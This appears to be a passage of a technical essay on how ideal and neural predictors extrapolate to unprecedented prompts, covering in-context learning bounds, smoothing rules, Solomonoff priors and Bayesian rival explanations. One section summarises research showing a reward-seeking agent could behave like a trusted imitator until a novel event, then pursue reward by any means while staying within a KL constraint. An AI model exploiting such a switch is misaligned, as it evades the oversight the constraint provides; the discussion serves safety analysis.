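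A prompt about alien contact has no precedent. Two predictors trained on the same large corpus may agree closely about the next document. But if their forecasts differ by δ, their forecasts given a prompt x can differ by up to 2δ/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the prompt, so their agreement extends to the prompt only once δ is smaller than p(x).

### A much better bound for Bayesians

A Bayesian predictor does much better after rare prompts than its loss alone would guarantee. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik consider a predictor that averages over many hypotheses and gives the true one a prior weight of at least w. They show that the expected total error of its forecasts over an infinite sequence, measured by the Hellinger distance, is at most ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8, so the expected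 number of forecasts with an error of 0.1 or more is at most 138. An error of 0.1 is about the gap between a 50% and an 80% chance of rain.

This guarantee, too, applies to the sequence that occurs. In one of their examples, a sequence of zeros and ones has a 1/(2n³) chance of a 1 at step n, so there is about a 45% chance that no 1 ever appears. If none appears, a predictor that favours simple hypotheses correctly learns to expect zeros, but it overestimates the tiny chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

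We can use their starting point to derive a bound for rare prompts. Because the predictor q is an average in which the truth p has weight w, it gives every text at least w times its true probability. Dividing by the probability of the prompt yields

$$D_x \le \ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

For w = 10^−6 and p(x) = 10^−9, this is 13.8 + 20.7 = 34.5 nats for the whole continuation, instead of ten million. The figure is lower because each hypothesis makes predictions about both common and rare texts, so evidence from common texts can count for or against what a hypothesis predicts about rare ones.

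But the data may be unable to raise w. Suppose that a rival hypothesis agrees with the truth about everything except what follows x, and that it starts out a thousand times more probable. A corpus that doesn't contain x leaves these odds unchanged, and so does the prompt itself, since both hypotheses give it the same probability. If these are the only two hypotheses left, the true one has a weight of 1/1001, and the predictor may lose up to 6.9 nats after x. That would be a small loss over a long text, because the true continuation would soon provide strong evidence against the rival. But when a model generates the text after x itself, it has only its own output to condition on, so if it starts with the rival's version of events, it gets no evidence that would correct the mistake.

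### Few-shot prompts are rare, and they work

People regularly give language models very unusual prompts and get good answers, which seems to contradict this pessimism. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, and in-context learning is the ability to learn a task from such examples.

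A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a prompt in which "Mahatma Gandhi" directly follows "German" contains an improbable step. Each additional example adds another such step and makes the whole prompt less probable, but the answers tend to improve.

Xie and colleagues explain this with a model of training text in which every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography". The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. An ideal predictor doesn't know the concept, so it averages over all of them:

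$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{concept, prompt}) \; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The abrupt join between one example and the next is improbable under every concept, so it does little to favour one over another. The text inside each example is much more probable under the right concept. Suppose each example provides 3 nats of evidence against a rival concept on average, while each join favours the rival by at most 2 nats. The rival's log-odds then fall by at least 1 nat per example on average, and after 20 examples its odds have fallen by a factor of about 485 million. The joins make the whole prompt improbable, but this improbability cancels when concepts are compared, as it did in the ratio formula.

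Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor's favourite answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, under these conditions:

- The concept behind the examples is one of those that generate the training text.
- Under that concept, any hidden state can follow any other, so the prompt is never impossible.
- The separator between examples, such as a line break, doesn't strongly favour one concept over another.
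- The examples start roughly the way text after a separator would start. The closer the second-best answer is to the best one, the closer this match has to be.
- For every rival concept, the evidence within an example outweighs the error from the joins, as in the case of 3 nats against 2.

If some rivals are too similar to satisfy the last condition, Xie and colleagues show, under some further assumptions, that the additional error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

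They also trained networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text with five hidden concepts. Accuracy increased with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. But in-context learning failed when the examples came from concepts not in the training data. It also failed for a network whose training text contained every possible transition between tokens, but in random order and without any concepts.

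For unprecedented events, I think the failure on new concepts matters more than the success on familiar ones. A few-shot prompt is a rare string, but its concept is familiar, and its examples show the model how names relate to nationalities. A report of alien contact contains no examples of what happens afterward, and if the training data lack the relevant concept, the prompt can't select it.

### How cheaply a model can get them wrong

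The theorem of Xie and colleagues also assumes that the model matches the training distribution exactly. Proposition 3.1 of Reizinger and colleagues shows what happens if the match is only almost exact. They take the same ideal predictor and change its answers to long few-shot prompts.

Suppose that after such a prompt the ideal predictor gives "Polish" a probability of 80% and "French" 10%. The altered model gives them 44% and 46%, so its most probable answer is now "French", but all its other predictions stay the same. The change adds at most 0.71 nats to the loss on texts with this layout, and a text only has this layout if separators turn up in exactly the right places. If each separator does so with a probability below 1/2, a text with 30 examples has a probability of less than one in a billion. The altered model's expected loss is therefore less than a billionth of a nat above the ideal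 predictor's, even though its most probable answer is wrong for every one of these prompts.

In general, the divergence is at most a constant times the probability of the layout, which falls exponentially with the number of examples. More examples give the ideal predictor more evidence about the concept, but they also reduce how much an imperfect model's wrong answers add to the divergence. Reizinger and colleagues alter the answers for one prompt length at a time. One could also alter them for all lengths above some threshold, since the added divergences form a geometric series with a small sum. Their proof sets aside the true concept, on the grounds that it is a single point in a continuum and so has zero prior weight. The result should still hold for a finite list of concepts, because under Xie and colleagues' assumptions a separator is never certain to come next.

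The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues show that the training distribution contains the right answer to a few-shot prompt, while Reizinger and colleagues show that a model can have a nearly perfect loss without giving that answer. Reizinger and colleagues constructed the altered model to show this, and nobody expects ordinary training to produce it. They accept that real models learn in context, even when their loss is clearly above the minimum, and attribute this to inductive bias.

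Experiments by Xie and colleagues support this claim. On one version of the artificial text, a 12-layer transformer reached a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of the few-shot prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do better because they resemble the hidden Markov models that produced the text. If so, the LSTM's architecture improved its few-shot accuracy in a way that the validation loss didn't measure.

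### Newer bounds and what they assume

More recent theory has tried to obtain guarantees for unusual prompts, either by making them less rare or by assuming more about the predictor.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves a guarantee that allows the training tasks to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are fairly common. Such a distribution can greatly lower the ε/p(x) bound for extreme tasks. Suppose a single number describes each task. If the number follows the standard bell curve, it lies more than 6 away from zero about twice in a billion draws. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example, this happens about once in a hundred draws. With ε = 0.01 nats, the bound for these extreme tasks drops from about five million nats to about one. This improvement is limited to tasks that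 the training data can include.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides the error of a simplified transformer into two parts. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian would have after reading the prompt, and the Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and that ideal. If the inputs in the prompt come from a different distribution than those in training, only the Bayes gap grows, in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.

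*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks drawn from a different distribution than the training tasks. Performance worsens at most in proportion to a version of the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For example, suppose moving a task by one unit changes the loss by at most 0.1 nats, and the new tasks are three units from the training tasks on average. The loss then rises by at most 0.3 nats, even if none of the new tasks occurred in training.

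These bounds don't divide by p(x), which makes them far more useful for rare prompts. They avoid the division by assuming that the predictor is regular, meaning that similar inputs lead to similar predictions. This assumption largely excludes the altered model of Reizinger and colleagues, whose most probable answer changes abruptly when a text has the layout of a long few-shot prompt. The bound can still be applied to that model, but only with a constant so large that it guarantees very little.

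The difficulty is deciding which inputs are similar, as with the earlier pair of sentences about a confirmed and a retracted signal. A good predictor isn't regular if we count the two sentences as close. If we count them as far apart, the confirmed signal may be far from anything in the training data, which makes the bound weak for the very inputs we wanted to apply it to.

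## What fills the gap: smoothing rules and simplicity priors

When the data don't determine what follows a prompt, the prediction must come from something else. In the word-counting models that came before neural networks, engineers wrote a formula for this, so we can see exactly what it does.

A bigram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it has followed the previous word. If "reading" occurred 4 times in the corpus and "glasses" followed it 3 times, the estimate is 3/4. A word that never followed "reading" gets zero, and if the previous word never occurred, the estimate is 0/0. Zero estimates can cause errors. For example, Chen and Goodman (1999) explain in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* that a typical speech recogniser can't choose the correct transcription of a sentence if the language model gives it probability zero, however clear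 the recording is. Smoothing rules avoid zero estimates by moving some probability from the word sequences that occurred to those that did not.

### One corpus, three answers

Suppose that a corpus consists of 100 two-word phrases, and that the second word is always "Francisco", "glasses", "signal" or "telescope". "Francisco" is the most common, but it only ever follows "San". We want the probability of each word after "interstellar", which the corpus doesn't contain. Here are the answers that three smoothing rules give:

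| Second word | Occurrences | Different first words | Add-one | Backoff | Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 60 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| glasses | 25 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| signal | 10 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| telescope | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Add-one smoothing adds 1 to the count of every pair:

$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(vw) + 1}{C(v) + V}$$

C(vw) is the number of times w followed v, C(v) is the number of times v occurred, and V is the number of possible next words. After "interstellar" both counts are zero, so each of the four words gets probability 1/4.

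A backoff model uses a shorter context when the longer one has no counts. A bigram model has only one word of context to drop, so it backs off to each word's overall frequency, and "Francisco" gets a probability of 60/100. The best-known version, Katz smoothing, also backs off when the context occurred but the pair didn't. It frees probability for unseen pairs by lowering the counts of rarely seen ones, and Katz suggested leaving counts above five unchanged.

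A 60% chance of "interstellar Francisco" is absurd, and Chen and Goodman use the same word to explain what is wrong with backing off to word frequency. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, have a parallel example. "Kong" may be more common than "glasses", but only because of "Hong Kong", so it is a poor guess for the end of "I can't see without my reading". Kneser–Ney smoothing therefore ignores how often a word occurred and counts the different words that came before it:

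$$P_{\text{cont}}(w) = \frac{\text{number of different words seen before } w}{\text{number of different word pairs seen}}$$

The corpus contains 1 + 10 + 6 + 3 = 20 different phrases, and "Francisco" is in one of them, so it gets 1/20.

All three rules use the same data, so the differences between 0.25, 0.60 and 0.05 come entirely from the rules. None of the answers is very good, since even Kneser–Ney gives "interstellar glasses" the highest probability. A person would choose "signal" or "telescope" because they know what "interstellar" means, and the 100 phrases contain no information about that.

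The choice of rule matters much less when the context is familiar. The full Kneser–Ney formula for word pairs is

$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{\max(C(vw) - d,\, 0)}{C(v)} + \lambda(v)\, P_{\text{cont}}(w)$$

where d is a fixed discount, often about 0.75, and λ(v) is d times the number of different words that followed v, divided by C(v). If "glasses" followed "reading" three times and "telescope" followed it once, then λ is 0.375, and "glasses" gets 0.5625 from its own count and 0.1875 from the fallback. If "reading" had occurred 4,000 times with the same two followers, λ would be about 0.0004 and the fallback would hardly count. After "interstellar", the model has only the fallback to go on. More phrases would improve the estimate of P_cont, but they would not reduce the model's reliance on it unless they contained "interstellar".

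### What held-out text can test

Data can settle some of this. The Good–Turing estimate treats a phrase that occurred r times as if it had occurred r* times, where

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

and n_r is the number of phrases that occurred exactly r times. Suppose that 8 of the 20 phrases occurred once and 2 occurred twice. A phrase that occurred once then counts as 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 occurrences, and all the phrases that never occurred get 8/100 between them. Chen and Goodman note that this estimate follows from a couple of weak assumptions and describes real data accurately when the n_r are large. But by itself it would divide the 8% equally among all the missing phrases, including "interstellar Francisco". That is why practical methods combine it with a fallback such as word frequency.

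We can also test a rule on more text of the same kind. Jurafsky and Martin describe a comparison by Church and Gale, who used two sets of 22 million words of newswire. Word pairs that occurred four times in the first set occurred on average 3.23 times in the second, and pairs absent from the first occurred 0.000027 times. Chen and Goodman tested whole smoothing methods this way, on text ranging from telephone conversations to the *Wall Street Journal*. Their own variant of Kneser–Ney consistently did best. It uses different discounts for pairs seen once, twice, and three or more times.

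Evidence supports the preference for Kneser–Ney, since words that have followed many different words do tend to turn up after new ones. But researchers can only find this out because ordinary text is full of new word pairs. We have no held-out collection of confirmed alien contacts, so we can't test whether the best rule for new word pairs would mislead us about contact.

### Solomonoff's prior

Many smoothing rules are equivalent to a prior. Add-one smoothing, for instance, gives the predictions of a Bayesian who initially considers every distribution over next words equally likely. Chen and Goodman mention attempts to derive other rules from more realistic priors, but those rules did slightly worse than the usual methods on the data tested.

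In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every predictor a computer can run. It uses a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average over hypotheses ν:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-\ell(\nu)}$$

Here ν(x) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to the text x, and ℓ(ν) is the length in bits of the program for ν. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts out 1,024 times less probable. To keep the total weight from exceeding 1, the programming language must not allow one complete program to be the beginning of another. The length of the shortest program that does a job is the job's Kolmogorov complexity, written K.

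Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains the appeal of the Solomonoff mixture. If some 500-bit program predicts the stock market well, the mixture's total loss will exceed that program's by at most 500 bits, no matter how long the sequence is.

A mixture over all computable predictors cannot itself be computed. Sterkenburg presents a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which shows that this is unavoidable. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor will never learn it. So no program, including any trained network, can learn every computable pattern. Each has to make assumptions that suit some patterns and not others.

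### An impossible prompt in a Bayesian mixture

Solomonoff's prior gives every prompt a nonzero probability, because some program outputs each one. But the prior applies to one long sequence. To use it for a language model, we would have to join the training texts and the prompt, and the prompt would count as evidence about the source of the texts. After a billion texts in which the a's come before the b's, the prompt "bbaab" would suggest that the source doesn't always put the a's first.

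Mészáros and colleagues think it more natural to keep training and prompting apart, and they explain how with a story. Bob has a language model, which generates a set of texts. His enemy Charlie then makes up an opening that the model would never produce, and Alice has to predict how the model will continue it. Charlie's choice of opening tells Alice nothing about how Bob's model works, so she judges the hypotheses by the earlier texts alone. Each hypothesis is a full list of next-token probabilities, including those after impossible openings. Her prediction is

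$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i \alpha(p_i \mid D)\; p_i(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad \alpha(p_i \mid D) \propto \alpha(p_i)\, p_i(D)$$

where D is the set of earlier texts and α(p_i) is the prior weight of hypothesis p_i.

Suppose two hypotheses remain that differ only after "bbaab", where one predicts an a and the other predicts a b. D can't change their odds. Mészáros and colleagues set the weights to 2^−K. If the program that predicts an a is five bits shorter, Alice gives a a probability of 32/33, or 97%, however many texts she has seen. In Solomonoff's original scheme, by contrast, any positive weights eventually lead to the right predictions on the sequence that occurs.

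We can use this method to answer a question about Bob's model, but someone who finds "bbaab" in a document would also have to ask how it got there.

Mészáros and colleagues designed the scheme partly to justify rule extrapolation, which means continuing to obey one rule of a language after a prompt has broken another. For example, a model might add an a to "bbaab" so that it has as many a's as b's. The researchers conjecture that models that approximate the scheme will be especially good at rule extrapolation.

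The shortest programs might not behave this way. For example, a program could wait until the text contains a b, then write b's until there are exactly as many b's as a's, and stop. On its own it only produces texts in the language. Given "bbaab", which has three b's and two a's, it would write b's forever. If we change "exactly as many" to "at least as many", it stops immediately. The two programs are about equally long and agree on every text in the language, but neither adds the a. A preference for short programs gives little weight to very contrived continuations, but it needn't favour the one that people find natural.

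### A twin for every hypothesis

Those two programs are an example of a more general pattern. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that in a mixture like Solomonoff's, every hypothesis has counterparts that make the same predictions until some new event happens and different predictions afterward.

A common way of training AI agents starts with a Bayesian predictor that learns to imitate trusted people. An agent then seeks reward, but has to keep its KL divergence from the imitator small, so that it won't do anything those people would never do. Developers fine-tune language models in a similar way.

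Let E be an event that has never happened before, ν any hypothesis, and g any other rule of behaviour that a program can carry out. We can turn the program for ν into a program for its twin ν′ by adding an instruction: as long as E has not happened, do what ν does, and afterwards follow g. The extra code has to recognise E and carry out g, so its length is about

$$\Delta = K(E) + K(g) + d$$

bits, where d is a small constant for the instruction itself. Because each extra bit halves the prior weight,

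$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \ge 2^{-\Delta}$$

Until E occurs, ν and ν′ make identical predictions, so their odds are still the prior odds when it does. Since every hypothesis has such a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight at that moment. The mixture therefore gives any continuation y a probability of at least 2^−Δ × g(y).

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues applies this to the reward-seeking agent. The rule g is now a policy π that achieves nearly the highest possible value of the agent's utility function U. A program can find π by searching for a policy whose value exceeds some target v. To do this it needs a description of U and the number v × ξ(h), where h is the history so far. So for every unprecedented E, and every v below the best possible value, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

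$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the trusted people's actual behaviour in such a situation or on the amount of training data. If E and U are simple, the agent can wait for E and then pursue reward by any means while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence.

How worrying this is depends on who uses the predictor. Suppose we could write the condition "a second observatory has confirmed an alien signal" and the rule "newspapers print only recipes" in 20 bits, though the real number would be much larger. The mixture would then give recipes a probability of at least about one in a million after contact. Anyone who samples a single continuation can ignore that, and Cohen and colleagues agree that such simple behaviours would seldom appear in samples from the imitator. The danger comes from an agent that looks for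 these behaviours, because the 20-bit penalty applies only once. Cohen and colleagues found a comparable switch to simple behaviour when they fine-tuned a language model.

For plain prediction, the larger problem is that one of the twins may be true. Suppose governments would depart from their usual behaviour after contact in a way that takes 20 bits to describe. The true hypothesis may then start out a million times less probable than the hypothesis that they behave as usual, and an ideal Bayesian would be confidently wrong.

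More data would help if they contained E, but a growing dataset comes to include every simple event only extremely slowly. Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that goes to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step number T arrives", which first happen at step T and take about as many bits to describe as the number T. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so some simple events happen very late. After a trillion steps, for example, step 10^100 is still to come, and after that there is step 10^(10^100).

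A round number on a clock rarely changes how the world works, so this proof doesn't show that we will keep encountering new events that matter. For those, Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that nobody has recorded before.

Cohen and colleagues consider the main limitation of their negative results to be that they rely on Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. They argue that it is still a good model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary of systems that come closer to it. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

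### Simple in which language?

Program length also depends on the programming language, which in theory means the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The usual reply is that this choice matters little. A program for one machine will run on another if we add a compiler, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes as reasonably small for reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, accept this reply for ordinary prediction. If a program generates the sequence, switching machines adds at most a constant number of errors, even if the sequence never ends.

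For an unprecedented event, that constant can decide the answer. In the example with "bbaab", the program that predicts an a was five bits shorter than its rival. In a language with a convenient command for the rival's behaviour, the rival could be five bits shorter instead. The odds would go from 32 to 1 in favour of a to 32 to 1 in favour of b, and no training text would give a reason to reject either language. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, even with endless data.

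Leike and Hutter show how bad an unlucky choice can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to a threatening environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward after a single deviation. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than a small amount ε from it, and so never discovers that the threat is empty. The threatening environment is a twin in the earlier sense, and the agent's confidence in it remains at 1/(1 + ε), which is 99% if ε is 0.01.

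Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so we can't exclude the dogmatic machine as unnatural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another. It failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. We could instead require short compilers to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. This requirement also may not be very strict, since with ε = 0.01, programs for the standard machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

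### What stands in for a prior in a neural network

There is evidence that a neural network's architecture, initial weights and training method together tend to favour simple functions, even though nobody gives the network an explicit prior.

Some of this bias is present before training. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments by Valle-Pérez and colleagues on networks that compute Boolean functions, which take several bits as input and return a single bit. With randomly chosen weights and no training, the networks computed simple functions far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely.

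Simplicity also seems to affect the order in which a network learns. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer on the toy language and tracked the probability it gave to every string of eight letters. At first the probabilities were about even. The network then gave more probability to strings in which the a's come before the b's, and only later favoured those with equal numbers of each. Mészáros and colleagues argue that the rule about order is simpler, and that their Bayesian scheme would also learn it first.

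The closest theoretical link to Solomonoff comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. Developers usually train with weight decay, which pushes all weights toward zero. Musat considers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. The smallest total size of the weights θ with which such a network can compute a function f satisfies

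$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where the sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the shortest program for f has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000, which corresponds to 50,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size.

So a network with the smallest possible weights computes something close to the simplest function that fits. But this holds only for the best solution, which training may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that common priors over weights, such as a bell curve for each weight, do not reproduce Solomonoff's prior over functions. The formula is further limited for unprecedented events because it allows errors that are small only relative to the total complexity. If twins had complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,020 bits, the 20-bit difference would be much too small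 for us to determine from the formula which one has the smaller weights.

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger (evhub) argues that the influence of inductive bias doesn't disappear as models and datasets grow. His evidence is double descent, in which a growing network's test performance can get worse around the size at which it first fits the training data perfectly, then improve again. Beyond that size every network fits perfectly, so he attributes the improvement to a bias toward simpler functions. Rohin Shah replies in the comments that more data should reduce the influence of bias if model size is fixed, and that he expects powerful AI systems to be too small for their data to reach this regime. Shah may be right about ordinary prompts, but the dispute doesn't affect twins, because they fit equally well with any amount of data.

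Another commenter, John Maxwell, points out that people use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions, which aren't always the same. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth. For the report of alien contact, a preference for smoothness might favour a continuation like those of the most similar cases, perhaps earlier false alarms, while a preference for short descriptions might favour one that follows whatever general rule about governments explains most of history.

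A bias toward simplicity does not guarantee good predictions either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and has a proof connecting it to performance on new data, while recent accounts of deep learning apply the word to individual models, for which there is no such proof. The paper also discusses an argument that the simplicity bias of standard networks comes from their activation functions, and that this bias suits image classification but not learning from tables of data.

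Neural networks also have a version of backoff. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that after a few hundred training updates, translation models predict words roughly in proportion to their overall frequency, whatever the context. Traces of this remain in trained models. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), a model's predictions tend to be closer to overall token frequencies when it is less confident, and some neurons directly move the predictions toward or away from those frequencies.

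*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar pattern for networks in general. As inputs get further from the training data, the predictions often approach the best guess possible without seeing the input. If 60% of the training photos show cats and 40% show dogs, a network that follows this pattern would give "cat" a probability of about 60% when the photo shows only static, which is the same kind of answer as 0.60 for "Francisco".

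### How much the data still decide

Both data and inductive bias determine what a model predicts about unprecedented events. Even in the four-word example, two of the rules calculated their answers from the 60 occurrences and 20 different phrases in the corpus. The rules differed in which features of the data they used.

A large network can use many more features. From ordinary text it can learn that "interstellar" appears in similar contexts to "cosmic" and "galactic". It can then predict "signal" after "interstellar" because "signal" has followed "cosmic" and "galactic", even if the exact phrase is new. The network learns this similarity from the data, but the assumption that similar words have similar continuations comes from the architecture and the training method. Held-out text can confirm that the assumption usually works.

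Many of these features remain useful after an unprecedented event. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token continuations. After a report of alien contact, a model trained on English will give nearly all of them a negligible probability, because it can reuse what it has learned about grammar, journalism and governments. A twin that abandons English grammar after contact fits the training data perfectly, but Solomonoff's prior gives it a lower probability because it needs an extra instruction, and a network would presumably need extra weights to implement it. Some bias against twins is desirable, since hardly anyone would want a predictor to take this one seriously.

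The data therefore determine most of the features that a network can reuse, and bias selects among the generalisations that fit the data. This choice matters more when those generalisations lead to different predictions. The predictions are nearly the same for the press conference after the contact report, but they differ on whether every owner of a transmitter would obey the rule against replying. "People obey rules that require little sacrifice" and "someone always breaks a rule that nobody can enforce" both fit a great deal of history, but the first suggests that everyone would obey and the second that someone would reply. The training data could strongly support both as rough generalisations, and the model's prediction would still depend on which one its training had led it to apply.

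## When an ideal predictor prefers another explanation

An ideal predictor gives every text exactly its probability under the training distribution, including texts about unprecedented events. It may still continue the report of alien contact as if no contact had happened, because its prediction depends on how likely genuine contact is compared with the other possible sources of the report.

For any two explanations H and R of some evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

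$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

Evidence that is equally probable under the intended reading H and a rival explanation R leaves their odds unchanged, however improbable the evidence is. But when a prompt is nearly impossible under H and less surprising under R, R can end up with most of the probability.

### Mrs Stewart's guesses

The physicist Edwin Jaynes worked through an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory* (2003). Gloria Stewart took part in a telepathy experiment in which she had a one in five chance of guessing each card correctly. In 37,100 trials, luck alone should have given her about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the published report, she made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

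If she could guess 25.4% of the cards correctly, her score would be about 10^136 times more probable than under pure luck. Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at 10^−10. If luck were the only alternative, the odds would favour telepathy by about 10^126 to 1.

Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because he could think of perhaps a hundred other ways the report could have come about. Someone might have kept the records badly, Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the researchers might have left out her bad days or invented the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Any of them could have produced the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. If deception had a prior of one in a thousand, for example, it would be ten million times more probable than telepathy both before and after the experiment. The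 data rule out luck, and nearly all of the probability that luck loses goes to deception. A higher score would have made luck even less probable, but it wouldn't have made telepathy more probable relative to deception.

Laplace made a similar observation in 1814 about people who report miracles. But this reasoning can also lead people to reject the truth. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore. They changed their minds after stones fell at L'Aigle in 1803 and French scientists studied the fragments, which a tall tale could not have produced. Similarly, when Jaynes and a colleague announced a method of signal analysis that was orders of magnitude better than the usual one, other researchers thought it more likely that the two were charlatans, until they could run the programs on their own data. A prompt can only supply text describing a stone or a working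 program.

A rival explanation can start out so improbable that nobody thinks to include it. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of Jaynes's book, has an example with eleven machines that make widgets. Ten of them produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. We test widgets from an unlabelled box, and each one is defective. If we consider only these two kinds of machine, 50 defective widgets in a row give odds of about 10^14 to 1 that the box came from the eleventh machine, even though that machine should have produced only about 17. So Jaynes adds a third hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, that a machine has broken down and now produces 99% defective widgets. The probabilities then develop as follows:

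| Defective widgets in a row | One in six defective | One in three defective | Broken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 99.997% |

The first seven widgets strongly favour the eleventh machine, and anyone who stopped there would be confident in that explanation. After four more widgets, the broken machine becomes the most probable explanation.

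Jaynes imagines a robot that does these calculations, and considers whether it should record "some unreliable human said that this is so" instead of the claim itself. He decides it usually shouldn't, because a robot that became sceptical in ways we couldn't control would be dangerous when we had to tell it something startling and true. An ideal predictor is like the sceptical robot, because it already includes every rival explanation and the user can't tell it to leave one out.

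### The contact report with numbers

For the contact report, we consider three explanations with illustrative priors. One text in a billion comes from genuine contact. For instance, contact might have a one in a million chance of happening in the period the texts cover, and if it happened, one text in a thousand would report it. One text in a million is fiction about contact. One in ten million is a prompt written to get an answer from a language model that later ended up on the internet. We assume that all three explanations are equally likely to produce this particular report.

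The user then adds endorsements to make the report more convincing, such as signed statements from three observatories, tables of measurements and an assurance that this is not a story. Such material might appear in half of genuine reports and half of the prompts, but in only one in ten thousand works of fiction.

| Explanation | Prior | After the report | Probability of the endorsements | After the endorsements |
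|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine contact | 10^−9 | 0.09% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Fiction | 10^−6 | 90.8% | 10^−4 | 0.2% |
| Prompt | 10^−7 | 9.1% | 0.5 | 98.8% |

The endorsements almost rule out fiction, as the user wanted. But nearly all of fiction's probability goes to the prompt explanation, which is still a hundred times more probable than genuine contact, so further endorsements of this sort can never raise the probability of genuine contact above 1/101, or 0.99%.

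Endorsements from observatories can also lower the probability of genuine contact. Suppose each endorsement would appear with probability 0.5 if the contact were real, because some observatories are slow to comment, and with probability 0.9 if someone had written the text as a prompt. Ten endorsements then multiply the odds that the text is a prompt by 1.8^10, or about 357, and the probability of genuine contact falls to about 0.003%.

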